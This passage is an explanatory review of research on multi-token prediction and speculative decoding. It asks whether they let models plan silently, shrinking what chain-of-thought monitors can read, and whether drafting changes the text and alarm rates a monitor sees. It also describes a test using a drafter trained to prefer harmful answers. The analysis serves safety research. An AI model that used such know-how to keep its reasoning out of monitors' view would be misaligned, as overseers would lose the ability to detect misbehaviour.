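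*Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis, 2025) separates the training effect from the architecture even more cleanly because it adds no heads. During fine-tuning, the method inserts extra tokens, called registers, between the ordinary ones and trains each register to predict a token some distance ahead. A register can read the ordinary tokens before it, but ordinary tokens cannot read registers. The registers are removed at inference, so the computation has the same form as the original model's. Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B did better on mathematics problems after this fine-tuning than after ordinary fine-tuning, even when ordinary fine-tuning used as much computation.

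Any effect of MTP on silent reasoning must therefore come from what the shared weights have learned. There is good evidence that they learn something lasting. When Gloeckle and colleagues fine-tuned models on a set of harder programming problems, the best approach overall was to remove the four-token model's extra heads and continue with next-token training alone. Teoh also removed the heads before fine-tuning the 1.2-billion-parameter models. On GSM8K, the next-token model then scored 47.7 percent, the MTP model 48.6 and the Soft-MTP model 49.7. On MATH-500, which has harder problems, the scores were 24.8, 23.2 and 25.0, so standard MTP did slightly worse than no MTP.

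### Next-token models already look ahead

Models trained only on the next token also have some lookahead, so not all the lookahead found in a model trained with MTP can be credited to MTP. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain how it arises in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. Later positions read earlier ones through attention, so the gradient from an error at a later token also reaches the earlier activations, and training can shape them to store information that is useful at later positions. Rofin and colleagues call this pre-caching. Every position also uses the same weights, so a feature that is useful at one position tends to appear at others where it has no immediate use. They call this circuit sharing.

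Rofin and colleagues tested the idea on a toy task. Each sequence began with random tokens and ended with copies of whichever tokens had most often followed the token "A". To predict the ending, the model had to keep track of which tokens came straight after an "A" in the random part, even though this didn't help it predict the next random token. A two-layer model learned the task under normal training, but not when the researchers blocked the gradients that run from later losses to earlier positions.

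The same study also examined a model trained on Othello moves. For squares that don't affect which moves are legal next, the immediate next-token loss made no clear contribution to the model's internal representation of the board, pre-caching made a small one, and circuit sharing made the largest. Much of what looks like preparation may therefore be a by-product of shared weights.

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about GPT-2, a small, early language model. Blocking the gradients from later tokens did little harm, which suggests that the features GPT-2 needs for the current token also happen to serve later ones. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models. MTP adds a shorter route for the same kind of signal, because the loss on a later token reaches the current activation through an extra head without passing through attention at a later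 position.

How much do the activations of an ordinary model contain about the token after next? Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch (2025), in *On Multi-Token Prediction for Efficient LLM Inference*, began with a calculation called marginalisation:

p(xₜ₊₂ | x₁, …, xₜ) = Σᵧ p(y | x₁, …, xₜ) · p(xₜ₊₂ | x₁, …, xₜ, y)

One experiment ran the model again for each plausible next token y, with y added to the text, and averaged the resulting predictions, weighted by how likely each y was. The models predicted the token after next reasonably well, and larger ones did better. Because the method runs the model once more for every candidate, it shows what the model can work out with extra passes, not what a single activation already holds. People sometimes cite the result as proof that next-token models contain multi-token predictions, but it doesn't establish that.

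Their other experiment comes closer to that. They froze a model, attached a new head to its second-to-last layer and trained only the head to predict the token after next in translations from German. For a model of 2.8 billion parameters, the right token was among the head's five best guesses 61 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for marginalisation. Training the trunk together with the head raised the figure to 67 percent at most. The head was a full transformer layer, so it may have computed part of the prediction, and the test covered only 50 passages. Still, the gap suggests that models trained on next-token prediction could look further ahead than they do. Mehra and colleagues found that the middle layers of large models settle on the next token early and have probably discarded other information by then.

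In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence because they changed the model's activations and observed the effect. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets, using a method that breaks activations down into interpretable features. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for possible rhyme words were already active. When they suppressed these features and injected others, the line ended differently. The same intervention at other positions had no effect.

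It is less clear how common this is. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui found that a linear probe could detect the coming rhyme at the line boundary in models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, more easily in larger models. They then swapped activations between runs to see which models depended on that information, and only Gemma-3-27B did. By contrast, *What's the Plan?* reports that adding a vector to the activations changed the planned rhyme, or the answer to a question, in many models. Perhaps a strong enough vector can redirect a model at a position it does not normally rely on, which would reconcile the results. In any case, detecting a plan with a probe does not establish that the model uses it.

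### Puzzles that require a plan

Researchers isolate the effect of multi-token prediction (MTP) by training pairs of models that differ only in their training objective. MTP helps most on puzzles whose first step depends on the last. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested small transformers on star graphs, in which several separate paths lead away from a start node. The models had to give the path to a given end node. Only the first step is difficult, because after that there is only one path to follow. With two paths of five nodes, next-token models scored 50 percent, which is chance, however much data they were trained on. Models trained to predict one extra token reached 100 percent with half a million examples. Both used only the next-token head to generate their answers.

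A shortcut partly explains this. During training the model is given the correct path so far, and can predict almost every node by following the only edge out of the previous one. It never has to learn the search that the first step requires. Huang and colleagues therefore also tried binary trees, which branch at every step and make this shortcut useless. On these trees, next-token models did improve with more data and more parameters, but MTP models remained ahead in most settings.

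For a simplified two-layer transformer, they proved what MTP does. One of their examples has the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, written as a list of numbers, followed by the end node 0 and the start node 3. The correct path is 3, 6, 0, so the model must produce 6. A model trained with MTP works backwards:

1. In layer 1, each position that matters looks at the token just before it. The final position, which holds the start node 3, picks up the end node 0. In the edge list, the position that holds 0 picks up 6, because the list contains the pair "6 0".
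2. In layer 2, the final position searches the edge list for the place where 0 occurs and copies what layer 1 stored there, which is 6.

A next-token model has the same two layers and could in principle hold the same solution, but gradient descent leads away from it. Before layer 2 has learned anything, it averages over all positions. The answer, 6, is somewhere in the edge list and never directly before the final position, so the gradient pushes layer 1 to spread its attention over the list and away from the preceding token. The extra head avoids this problem because, in the proof, it reads layer 1 directly and its target is the end node, which is always the preceding token. Layer 1 quickly learns to attend to that token, which makes layer 2's task easy.

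The proof covers three-node paths and one extra predicted token. Huang and colleagues also trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer on larger star graphs and observed the same attention pattern. They leave open whether the result extends to sequential modules, which most developers use.

Two further tasks, Countdown and 3-SAT, come closest to measuring silent reasoning. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In 3-SAT, it must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Huang and colleagues chose both because the model has to compute the full solution before it writes the first token. On Countdown, accuracy rose from 60.3 percent with next-token training to 64.9 percent when the model learned to predict seven tokens. On 3-SAT, it rose from 10.4 percent to 28.2 percent with two tokens and 87.5 percent with seven. The 3-SAT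 models wrote no intermediate steps, and the extra heads played no part in generating the answers.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, obtained more modest and more mixed results. Their one-layer models learned a single graph of 100 nodes from sample paths and then had to find paths between new pairs of nodes. In a pair of degree 0, training paths had already shown that the start leads to the target. Each higher degree, up to 3, requires the model to join further fragments that it never saw together. They also used Blocksworld, a classic planning problem about stacking blocks, with more or less training data. The table gives accuracy in percent for models that predict one or two tokens:

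| Task | Next-token | MTP, parallel heads | MTP, sequential modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, degree 0 | 92.6 | 92.0 | 93.7 |
| Paths, degree 1 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 88.8 |
| Paths, degree 2 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 67.8 |
| Paths, degree 3 | 30.8 | 36.1 | 31.9 |
| Blocksworld, least data | 45.6 | 42.4 | 51.3 |
| Blocksworld, most data | 77.9 | 76.3 | 80.2 |

Parallel heads helped most on the hardest paths, where sequential modules made no clear difference. This fits the expectation that a parallel head trains the trunk more strongly to look ahead. But parallel heads did worse than training without MTP on easy paths and in Blocksworld.

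The theory in the same paper suggests a reason for both the gains and the losses. If the training data contain an edge from k to m and paths from m to the target, the loss on the token after next strengthens the weight that marks k as leading to the target, even if no training path showed this. It may also strengthen links between nodes that have no edge. A small model has limited room for the additional information. On graphs of 300 nodes, plain two-token training reduced accuracy on degree-2 paths from 56.2 to 50.1 percent. When Zhong and colleagues enlarged the model's vectors from 120 to 320 numbers, two-token training was again more accurate, at 57.5 percent compared with 55.9.

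### Looking for the plan in the activations

If MTP made models plan further ahead, one might expect their activations to contain more about later tokens. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tested this on twins with the architecture of GPT-3 Small. They trained a separate network to compress all of a model's activations over the prompt, apart from the top layer, into a single code from a limited set. They did the same for the top-layer vector at each token that the model went on to write. Then they measured the mutual information between the two codes:

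I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

This is zero if the codes are unrelated, and it grows the more one code reveals about the other.

The planning horizon, the distance over which this information persists, depended mainly on the task. When the models continued sentences of an artificial grammar, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens, and only slightly more slowly in the MTP model. In path-finding, both models' prompt activations contained a good deal of information about later nodes. On short paths, they contained more about the second intermediate node than about the first, as if the model had worked back from the goal. On long paths, the information was spread slightly more evenly across the nodes in the MTP model.

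They also tested whether a model keeps alternatives in mind, which they call branch awareness. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy that led nowhere useful, with no shared intermediate nodes. For the problems that a model solved, they compared how much its activations revealed about the correct path it did not write with how much they revealed about the decoy. A ratio above 1 means that the activations contain more about the unused correct path:

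| Task | Objective | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short paths | Next-token | 7.60 ± 0.78 | 92% |
| Short paths | MTP | 6.29 ± 0.17 | 88% |
| Long paths | Next-token | 1.45 ± 0.01 | 60% |
| Long paths | MTP | 1.82 ± 0.27 | 85% |

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the two objectives show no consistent differences. On both tasks the more accurate model also has the higher ratio, so the ratio may only reflect how well a model has learned the task. The method also compresses thousands of numbers into one code and gives only averages over many prompts, so it could miss a difference that matters. Even so, MTP raised accuracy on long paths by 25 percentage points while changing the measured horizon only slightly. An MTP model may use its lookahead better without having much more of it.

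### Less to write, or easier to read?

The worrying interpretation for anyone who relies on reading the CoT is that a model with more of its plan in its activations has less need to write the plan down. The best support for this is the 3-SAT results, which show that changing only the training objective can take a network that works without written steps from mostly failing a problem to mostly solving it.

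But the puzzle models are tiny networks that learned one task from scratch, from examples with no written working. We do not know whether a large model that can already search for a solution in its CoT would stop doing so after MTP training. The tests closest to real use show little sign of a large change. MTP did not improve multiple-choice answers in Gloeckle and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models, and barely improved them in Teoh's models. Even if a model can do more without writing, it may not write less, since current models often write out steps they could do silently.

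Huang and colleagues offer the more hopeful interpretation that MTP favours interpretable circuits. Their trained MTP model had a sharp attention pattern that a person can follow, whereas the next-token model's attention was diffuse. However, the next-token model had failed the task, so it had no working circuit to compare. Showing that MTP makes reasoning more legible would require comparing an MTP model and a next-token model that both solve the task.

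The extra heads might also help monitors directly, because they translate part of the trunk's lookahead into readable tokens. However, they don't predict far ahead. DeepSeek-V3's module predicts one token beyond the next, and a monitor of the output will see that token a moment later anyway. Standard MTP may also make some interpretability methods less informative, specifically those that read intermediate activations through the output matrix. Teoh measured this matrix's effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions it uses, and found 496 for the next-token model, 131 for standard MTP and 437 for Soft-MTP.

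The two interpretations are compatible, because MTP could leave less for a CoT monitor to read and also make the activations easier to probe. It would then hurt or help a company's monitoring depending on which kind of monitor the company uses. On present evidence, neither effect looks large when developers train on the usual one to three extra tokens.

A direct test would compare the CoT monitorability of twin models trained with and without MTP, but no such comparison appears to have been published. The twins would need the same data, the same number of layers between input and next token, and the same reinforcement learning afterwards. Researchers could then compare how many problems each model solves without a CoT, how long its CoTs are on problems that both solve, and how often a monitor catches misbehaviour at a fixed rate of false alarms. The models would also have to be much larger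 than Teoh's, since a model of 1.2 billion parameters does not reason well enough in text for researchers to infer much about current agents. Existing models are a poor substitute for such twins. DeepSeek used MTP in V4 and dropped it in V4.1-Flash, but it also changed how the newer model compresses its KV cache, so either change could explain a difference between them.

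## Does speculative decoding change the text a monitor reads?

Speculative decoding generates text faster without changing the probability of any output, as long as the software follows the algorithm exactly. A fast drafter proposes tokens, and the target model checks them. The drafter may be an extra head from multi-token prediction (MTP) or one of many other components. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) and *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method independently.

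### One round of drafting and checking

Let q(x) be the probability that the drafter gives to token x at some position, and p(x) the probability that the target gives it. (Chen and colleagues use the two letters the other way round.) If the drafter proposes γ tokens at a time, a round goes as follows:

1. The drafter samples γ tokens, and the software records the distribution q from which each one came.
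2. The target runs once over the whole draft. Every position in a pass yields a prediction for the token after it, so this one pass gives p for all γ drafted positions and for the position after them.
3. The software goes through the draft from left to right and accepts each token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). It always accepts a token that the target considers at least as likely as the drafter did. If the target considers it half as likely, the software accepts it half the time.
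4. At the first rejection, the software discards the rejected token and everything after it. It then draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q, scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1: p′(x) = max(0, p(x) − q(x)) / Σ max(0, p − q), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.
5. If the software has accepted the whole draft, it draws one more token from the target's distribution for the next position.

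A round therefore commits at least one token and at most γ + 1. vLLM's *Exploring Speculative Decoding in vLLM on AMD GPUs* (2026), a guide to an open-source program for running language models, gives an example with the prompt "The weather today is". The drafter proposes "sunny and warm outside". The software accepts "sunny" and "and", but the target selects "clear" instead of "warm". The software also discards "outside", because the drafter predicted it as a continuation of "warm". The text is now "The weather today is sunny and clear", with three tokens produced by one target pass.

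Some systems use greedy decoding, which means they always take the most probable token instead of sampling. For these systems, the rule in step 3 is to accept a drafted token only if it is the target's most probable token.

### Why the probabilities stay the same

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, and a drafter that is too fond of the first:

| Token | Target p | Drafter q | Accepted if drafted | Drafted and accepted | Added as replacement | Total |
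|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 5/7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | always | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | always | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The software rejects two in seven of the proposals of A, which lowers A's probability from 0.7 to 0.5. It accepts 80 percent of all drafted tokens and replaces the other 20 percent. Since p exceeds q only for B and C, by 0.1 each, half the replacements are B and half are C, and every token ends up with exactly the target's probability.

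Drawing the replacement from p itself would give A half of that 20 percent as well, making the totals 0.60, 0.26 and 0.14.

The general proof, which Chen and colleagues set out in full, follows the same two routes. Token x appears either because the drafter proposed it and the software accepted it, or because the software rejected something and drew x as the replacement:

P(x) = q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) + P(rejection) · p′(x)

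The first term equals min(p(x), q(x)). Summing it over the vocabulary gives the total chance of acceptance, so

P(rejection) = 1 − Σ min(p, q) = Σ [p − min(p, q)] = Σ max(0, p − q)

where the second step uses the fact that p adds up to 1. This sum is also the denominator of p′, so the two cancel and leave

P(x) = min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x)

If p(x) is the smaller of the two, the first term is p(x) and the second is zero. If q(x) is smaller, the terms add up to q(x) + p(x) − q(x), which is again p(x).

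The proof holds even if the drafter is poor. A drafter that guessed at random would slow the system down but would not change the output's distribution.

Each committed token therefore has the probability that the target model assigns it given the committed text before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities, so speculative decoding doesn't change it either. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (Yin, Chen and colleagues) states this as a theorem about complete sequences.

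Chen and colleagues also tested the method on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the model scored 45.1 percent with ordinary generation and 47.0 percent with drafting. The researchers drew 100 samples for each of 164 problems. The scores are equivalent to solving 74 and 77 problems, a difference that chance easily explains. The proof is much stronger evidence than these scores, because a benchmark would not reveal a small change in the rare behaviour that monitors are meant to detect.

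The 80 percent in the example also determines how many tokens a pass yields. If the software accepts each draft with the same probability α, regardless of the others, the first k drafts all survive with probability αᵏ. The expected number of tokens per target pass is then

1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

For α = 0.8 and five drafted tokens, the formula gives 3.69. Real acceptance rates vary with the text and the position in the draft, so this is only an estimate.

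### The same text, the same error rates

For a monitor that reads only committed text, the consequence follows directly. Let y be everything an agent writes in a run, together with the results of its tool calls. Let b(y) be 1 if the run is misbehaving and 0 if it is innocent, and let m(y) be the chance that the monitor flags it. The true positive rate is

TPR = Σ P(y) b(y) m(y) / Σ P(y) b(y)

with both sums over all possible runs. Speculative decoding leaves P(y) as it was, and b and m depend only on y, so the TPR is the same with or without it. The same argument applies to the false positive rate, and to AUROC, which depends on nothing but these two rates. It also covers the chain of thought (CoT), since the model generates those tokens in the same way as its answer. The CoT does not get shorter or less legible on average.

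These rates are per run, so a company that uses the extra speed to run twice as many agents will also get twice as many false alarms a day. An operator also has less time to stop an agent in the middle of a task. An agent's behaviour could also change if its environment depends on real time, for example if it has an hour to finish a job and can now take more steps. These effects don't make a given transcript harder to judge.

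### What happens to rejected drafts

The target processes the rejected tokens, but they add no information to the keys and values it computes for the accepted ones. In the weather example, the target computes keys and values at every layer for "sunny", "and", "warm" and "outside". Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the keys and values for "sunny" and "and" contain nothing about "warm" or "outside". They are the same as in ordinary generation, apart from tiny rounding differences.

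After the rejection, the software removes the entries for "warm" and "outside" from the KV cache or marks them as invalid. The next pass starts from "clear", whose keys and values the target has not computed yet, and can attend only to the committed text. The target therefore cannot use a rejected draft as a scratchpad.

The software draws the replacement token from the same distribution, p′, whichever token it rejected. This is because p′ depends only on the distributions p and q, and both follow from the text before that position.

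When the target accepts a draft, the drafter affects which word appears in that run, much as a different random seed would, but it can't make any word more likely than the target makes it. The target also gains no extra depth for unwritten reasoning, because one target pass still computes each new token's distribution from the committed text.

A company could log the rejected drafts, but they would reveal little about the target model's reasoning because they are the drafter's predictions. A probe on the target model should skip them, or it will score text that isn't in the target's output.

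### What the proof requires

First, the drafter must sample each token from the same q that the software uses in the acceptance test. Suppose the drafter in the three-token example always proposes A, its most probable token, while the software still records q(A) as 0.7. The software accepts A five times in seven and splits the remainder equally between B and C, so the output probabilities are about 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14. Always proposing A is harmless if the software records q(A) as 1. It then accepts A half the time and draws replacements from B and C in the ratio 3 to 2, so the output probabilities are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

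This requirement for exact probabilities rules out some drafters. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the drafter that DeepSeek uses for its current models. Cheng and colleagues note that many methods for generating tokens in parallel cannot readily supply these probabilities, for example because they revise the block several times. One earlier drafter of this kind works only with greedy decoding. Cheng and colleagues designed theirs to give an exact probability for every drafted token.

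Operators often change the probabilities before sampling, for instance by lowering the temperature to favour likely tokens or by excluding unlikely ones. Chen and colleagues note that speculative decoding still works if the software makes these changes before the acceptance test. The output then matches what the target model would produce under the same settings.

A less obvious condition concerns how many drafted tokens the target checks. Checking takes up capacity that other users could use, so a busy system may want to check only the promising ones. The decision to check a token must not depend on what that token turned out to be. Cheng and colleagues show why with two tokens, to which the target gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the drafter 0.5 each. Suppose a scheduler looks at the finished draft. If the first token is A, the continuation looks promising, so the scheduler sends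 the draft to the target, which always accepts A. If the first token is B, the scheduler drops the draft, and the target samples a new token from its own distribution. A then appears with probability

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85

instead of 0.7. Every draft that reached the acceptance test went through it correctly, and the output is still wrong. The theoretical version of DSpark avoids this by deciding token by token and stopping as soon as one more check would reduce the expected throughput. The production version sets the limit from confidence estimates made two steps earlier, before the current draft existed.

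Rounding can also change the text, by changing which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, after which the texts diverge. vLLM's documentation page *Speculative Decoding* therefore describes the method as lossless only up to the precision of the hardware. Because two transcripts of the same prompt may differ even under greedy decoding, a test of whether drafting affects a monitor should compare alarm rates over many runs. Larger deviations occur when developers deliberately relax the acceptance rule or implement it incorrectly.

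Finally, the proof guarantees only that the output matches that of the target the company deploys. If the company trained that target together with MTP modules, as DeepSeek did with V3, the training may have changed the model, and the proof doesn't cover that change. Training DSpark, the drafter that later replaced those modules, doesn't change the main model in this way. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company first trained DSpark with the main model frozen, then trained the two together without letting gradients from the drafter reach the main model.

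### What today's drafters read from the target

The original kind of drafter is a separate small language model that takes only the text as input. Chen and colleagues gave Chinchilla, which has 80 layers, a drafter with 4 billion parameters and 8 layers. On current chips, a separate drafter often doesn't save time, because even a tiny model has a fixed overhead for every token. *Exstill* (2026) reports that a model with half a billion parameters took 1.3 milliseconds per token on Nvidia's B300 chip, and concludes that such a drafter takes more time than it saves. The paper presents a rival processor, so its conclusion may be biased, but developers have indeed moved to drafters that attach to the target model and reuse its hidden states.

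Three designs of this kind come from Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EAGLE-3*, from Chen, Liang and Liu (2026), in *DFlash*, and from Cheng and colleagues. The vLLM guide compares them with two forms of MTP:

| Drafter | What it reads from the target | How it drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate small model | Only the text | One token at a time |
| Built-in MTP module | A hidden state, plus the current token | One token at a time |
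| Separate MTP drafter (Gemma 4) | Activations and the target's KV cache | One token at a time |
| EAGLE-3 | Hidden states from low, middle and high layers | One token at a time |
| DFlash | Hidden states from several layers, fed into every layer of the drafter | A whole block in one pass |
| DSpark | The same as DFlash | A block in one pass, then a quick correction from left to right |

EAGLE-3 has a single transformer layer. For the text "How can I", it takes the target's hidden states for "How" and "can" at three levels, merges them into one vector per position, and combines these vectors with the embedding of "I" to predict "do". To draft the token after "do", it would need the target's hidden state for "I", but the target has not processed "I" yet. EAGLE-3 substitutes its own output vector, and Li and colleagues train it on such substitutes so that it can handle its own errors.

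DFlash instead takes the last committed token followed by a row of blanks, and fills in all the blanks at once. Drafting time therefore hardly depends on the draft's length, so the drafter can have more layers, usually five. The version for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has about 1 billion parameters of its own, according to *DScale* (2026).

The speedup from drafting depends heavily on the drafter's access to the target's hidden states. When Chen, Liang and Liu trained a five-layer drafter without that access, generation was only two to three times as fast as with no drafter. They infer that the target's hidden states already contain information about several future tokens, which would fit the lookahead that researchers have found in ordinary models. This evidence is indirect, because the hidden states also save the drafter from having to interpret the context itself,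 and a drafter with a billion parameters can predict a good deal on its own.

A drafter that fills in all the blanks at once chooses each token independently of the others, so where both "of course" and "no problem" would fit, it may propose "of problem". DSpark adds a small component that adjusts each token's probabilities according to the token just before it, so that "of" makes "course" more likely. On chat, the target accepts 72 percent of DFlash's tokens at the first position and 63 percent at the last, counting only cases where it has accepted all the earlier tokens. For EAGLE-3, the rate rises from 53 to 74 percent. DFlash usually still gets more tokens accepted per round, because a rejection at the first position wastes the entire draft.

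DFlash also starts every block from fresh blanks, even at positions it drafted in the previous round. *DFlow* (2026) describes this behaviour and proposes to pass information from the check into the next draft. Information about rejected guesses could then change q in later rounds, but this need not change the distribution of the text a monitor reads, because the proof holds for any q that is fixed before the drafter samples the token.

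### How much faster generation becomes

The average time per token in speculative decoding is the time to draft and check a round, divided by the number of tokens committed in that round. Chinchilla took 14.1 milliseconds per token and its drafter took 1.8, so a round with four drafted tokens takes a little over 21 milliseconds. The measured average on programming tasks was 5.73 milliseconds per token, 2.46 times as fast as Chinchilla alone, so each round must have yielded almost four tokens on average. On summaries of news articles, generation was about twice as fast.

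Newer drafters give larger speedups under good conditions. Chen, Liang and Liu tested DFlash on Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, in which the model writes a CoT before it answers. On three sets of difficult mathematics and science questions, generation was 4.2 to 4.6 times as fast with greedy decoding and 3.7 to 4.0 times as fast with sampling. Speedups like these should make companies somewhat less eager to replace written reasoning, because they reduce the time it takes without removing any of it.

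The gain shrinks as more people use the same chip. With one user, checking extra tokens costs almost nothing, but with many users the checks compete with other people's requests. Chen, Liang and Liu measured this for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, with speeds relative to generation without drafting:

| Requests at the same time | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
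| EAGLE-3, 10 drafted tokens | 1.6× | 1.5× | 1.4× | 1.2× | 1.0× |
| EAGLE-3, 60 drafted tokens | 1.9× | 1.6× | 1.3× | 0.9× | 0.6× |
| DFlash, blocks of 10 | 2.4× | 2.2× | 2.1× | 1.8× | 1.6× |

EAGLE-3 made a busy system slower than no drafting when it drafted 60 tokens, arranged as a tree of alternative continuations. Li and colleagues had reported a 1.38-fold gain in throughput with 64 requests, so the result depends on the settings.

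Comparisons between drafters also depend on how their developers trained them. In Chen, Liang and Liu's own tests with sampling, DFlash got 5.98 tokens per round on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B as the target, against at most 3.59 for a version of EAGLE-3 that others had trained. Cheng and colleagues retrained all the drafters on the same data, let each propose seven tokens, and found a much smaller difference:

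| Tokens per round, Qwen3-8B | EAGLE-3 | DFlash | DSpark |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 5.30 | 5.33 | 6.17 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 4.33 | 4.64 | 5.52 |
| Chat (MT-Bench) | 2.66 | 3.11 | 3.72 |

Speed depends on drafting time as well as tokens per round, and EAGLE-3 needs seven steps for a draft that DFlash produces in one. The table also shows that the target accepts more of each draft for mathematics and code than for conversation, which is less predictable.

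The most realistic figures come from DeepSeek's live traffic. DeepSeek previously used its MTP module to draft only one extra token, because longer fixed-length drafts reduced total throughput at busy times. DSpark drafts up to five, and the target model checks fewer of them as the load rises. At the same total throughput, each user of DeepSeek-V4-Flash received text 60 to 85 percent faster than with the MTP module, and each user of V4-Pro received it 57 to 78 percent faster. Liquid AI's *Up to 3.2x Faster Inference with LFM2.5-DSpark* (2026) advertises a larger best-case gain for Liquid AI's own models.

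*Hybrid Spark* (2026) reports that on text-editing tasks with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, DSpark's yield fell from about 6.5 tokens per round with contexts under 6,000 tokens to 2.7 with contexts over 12,000. Agents often work with contexts much longer than 12,000 tokens, so the agents that most need monitoring may gain less speed than the headline figures suggest.

Yin and colleagues proved that, with one draft per round, no rule for accepting and replacing tokens can reject fewer tokens on average than the standard rule without changing the output distribution. Developers who want more speed have to improve the drafter, let the target check several alternative drafts at once, or accept tokens that the standard rule would reject, which changes the distribution of the text a monitor reads.

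## When does the promise of identical output fail?

The proof behind speculative decoding implies that a drafter with harmful preferences cannot make the target's text more harmful. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this in working software and found no sign of harm, at least when the model always picks its most probable token. The protection disappears when developers relax the acceptance rule or let a small model write whole steps of the reasoning. It also doesn't cover tool calls that an agent's software starts before the target has confirmed them.

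### A direct test at temperature zero

Kadadekar's June 2026 study used three pairs of small models on vLLM. One pair came from Llama 3.2, with a 3-billion-parameter target and a 1-billion-parameter drafter, and the other two came from Qwen 2.5. Each target answered the same 953 prompts with and without a drafter. About half the prompts tested knowledge, and the rest came from four safety benchmarks: AdvBench (harmful requests that a model should refuse), the study's own set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal), BBQ (social bias) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

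This core study of 16,783 samples found no detectable effect, so Kadadekar added 48,072 samples under other conditions, some chosen to provoke an effect. The harshest condition used an adversarial drafter, trained on human preference data with the labels swapped so that it learned to prefer the harmful answer. On its own, this drafter refused 2 percent of AdvBench requests, compared with 93 percent for the original. The target's output was still byte-for-byte identical with either drafter in all 4,006 samples. A heavily compressed drafter made no difference either. Another 4,006 samples came from a target with 70 billion parameters, but Kadadekar never ran that target without a drafter, so those samples can't be used to measure the effect of drafting.

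Kadadekar counted two safety rates as equivalent if a statistical test placed the difference within 3 percentage points. In the core study, 25 of 27 comparisons passed. The other two compared results on knowledge tests where both versions had perfect scores, and the statistical test's formula doesn't work in that case.

These equivalence tests are weaker than the 3-point margin suggests, because for any one pair of models the core study could not reliably detect changes smaller than 7.4 to 8.3 points. Comparing the answers directly gives better evidence. With the standard acceptance rule, 2,592 of 2,859 answers were identical with and without drafting, and only 10 of the 267 that differed got a different safety label. Even if all 10 had changed in the same direction, the overall safety rate would have moved by only 0.7 points.

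The study's main gap is that it did not test sampling at higher temperatures, which many systems use. Greedy decoding never uses the drafter's recorded probabilities or the special distribution for replacing rejected tokens, so a mistake in either would go unnoticed at temperature zero. Some runs used a relaxed acceptance rule, but at temperature zero that rule is almost the same as the strict one. Kadadekar also did not test agents, monitors or drafters like EAGLE-3.

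### Rounding and near-ties

The 267 differing answers come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast GPU programs choose the order of addition according to the shape of the calculation. A pass that checks four positions has a different shape from a pass that computes one, and serving more users also changes the shape. Willison (2025), in *11th September 2025*, quotes research from the company Thinking Machines, which concludes that changing server load, and therefore batch size, is the main reason language model services give varying answers. A developer writing as monishver11, in *Investigating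 Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, describes an automated vLLM test that compares drafting, with four positions per check, to ordinary generation. On one type of GPU, the test sometimes failed at temperature zero, even with a setting that is supposed to make results independent of batch size.

Such errors matter only when the top tokens are nearly tied. If the target model gives "so" 40.01 percent and "thus" 40.00, a rounding error can swap their order, but not if the figures are 60 and 20. *MarginGate* (2026) found that these swaps are rare and that the KV cache shows no measurable drift before the first one. Rechecking the steps with the smallest gaps, about 19 percent of steps for Llama-3.1-8B, was enough to make the output fully repeatable.

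Outputs can diverge widely after a flip. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that, under greedy decoding, a reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9 percent and its response length by up to 9,000 tokens between hardware setups. The variation almost vanished with 32-bit numbers.

For a monitor this is mostly noise, because nothing about rounding errors would systematically favour the drafter's preferences or make misbehaviour harder to see. When Kadadekar switched the models to a different 16-bit number format, only 36 to 53 percent of the outputs stayed identical, depending on the pair, but none of the 600 changed answers that Kadadekar inspected had turned from a refusal into compliance or the reverse. The largest change in a safety score was 2.7 points. Kadadekar counts this as equivalent because it is within the 3-point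 limit, although a difference so close to the limit would need far more prompts to pass an equivalence test. Because the outputs can change, a reviewer can't rely on rerunning a prompt to recover what an agent wrote.

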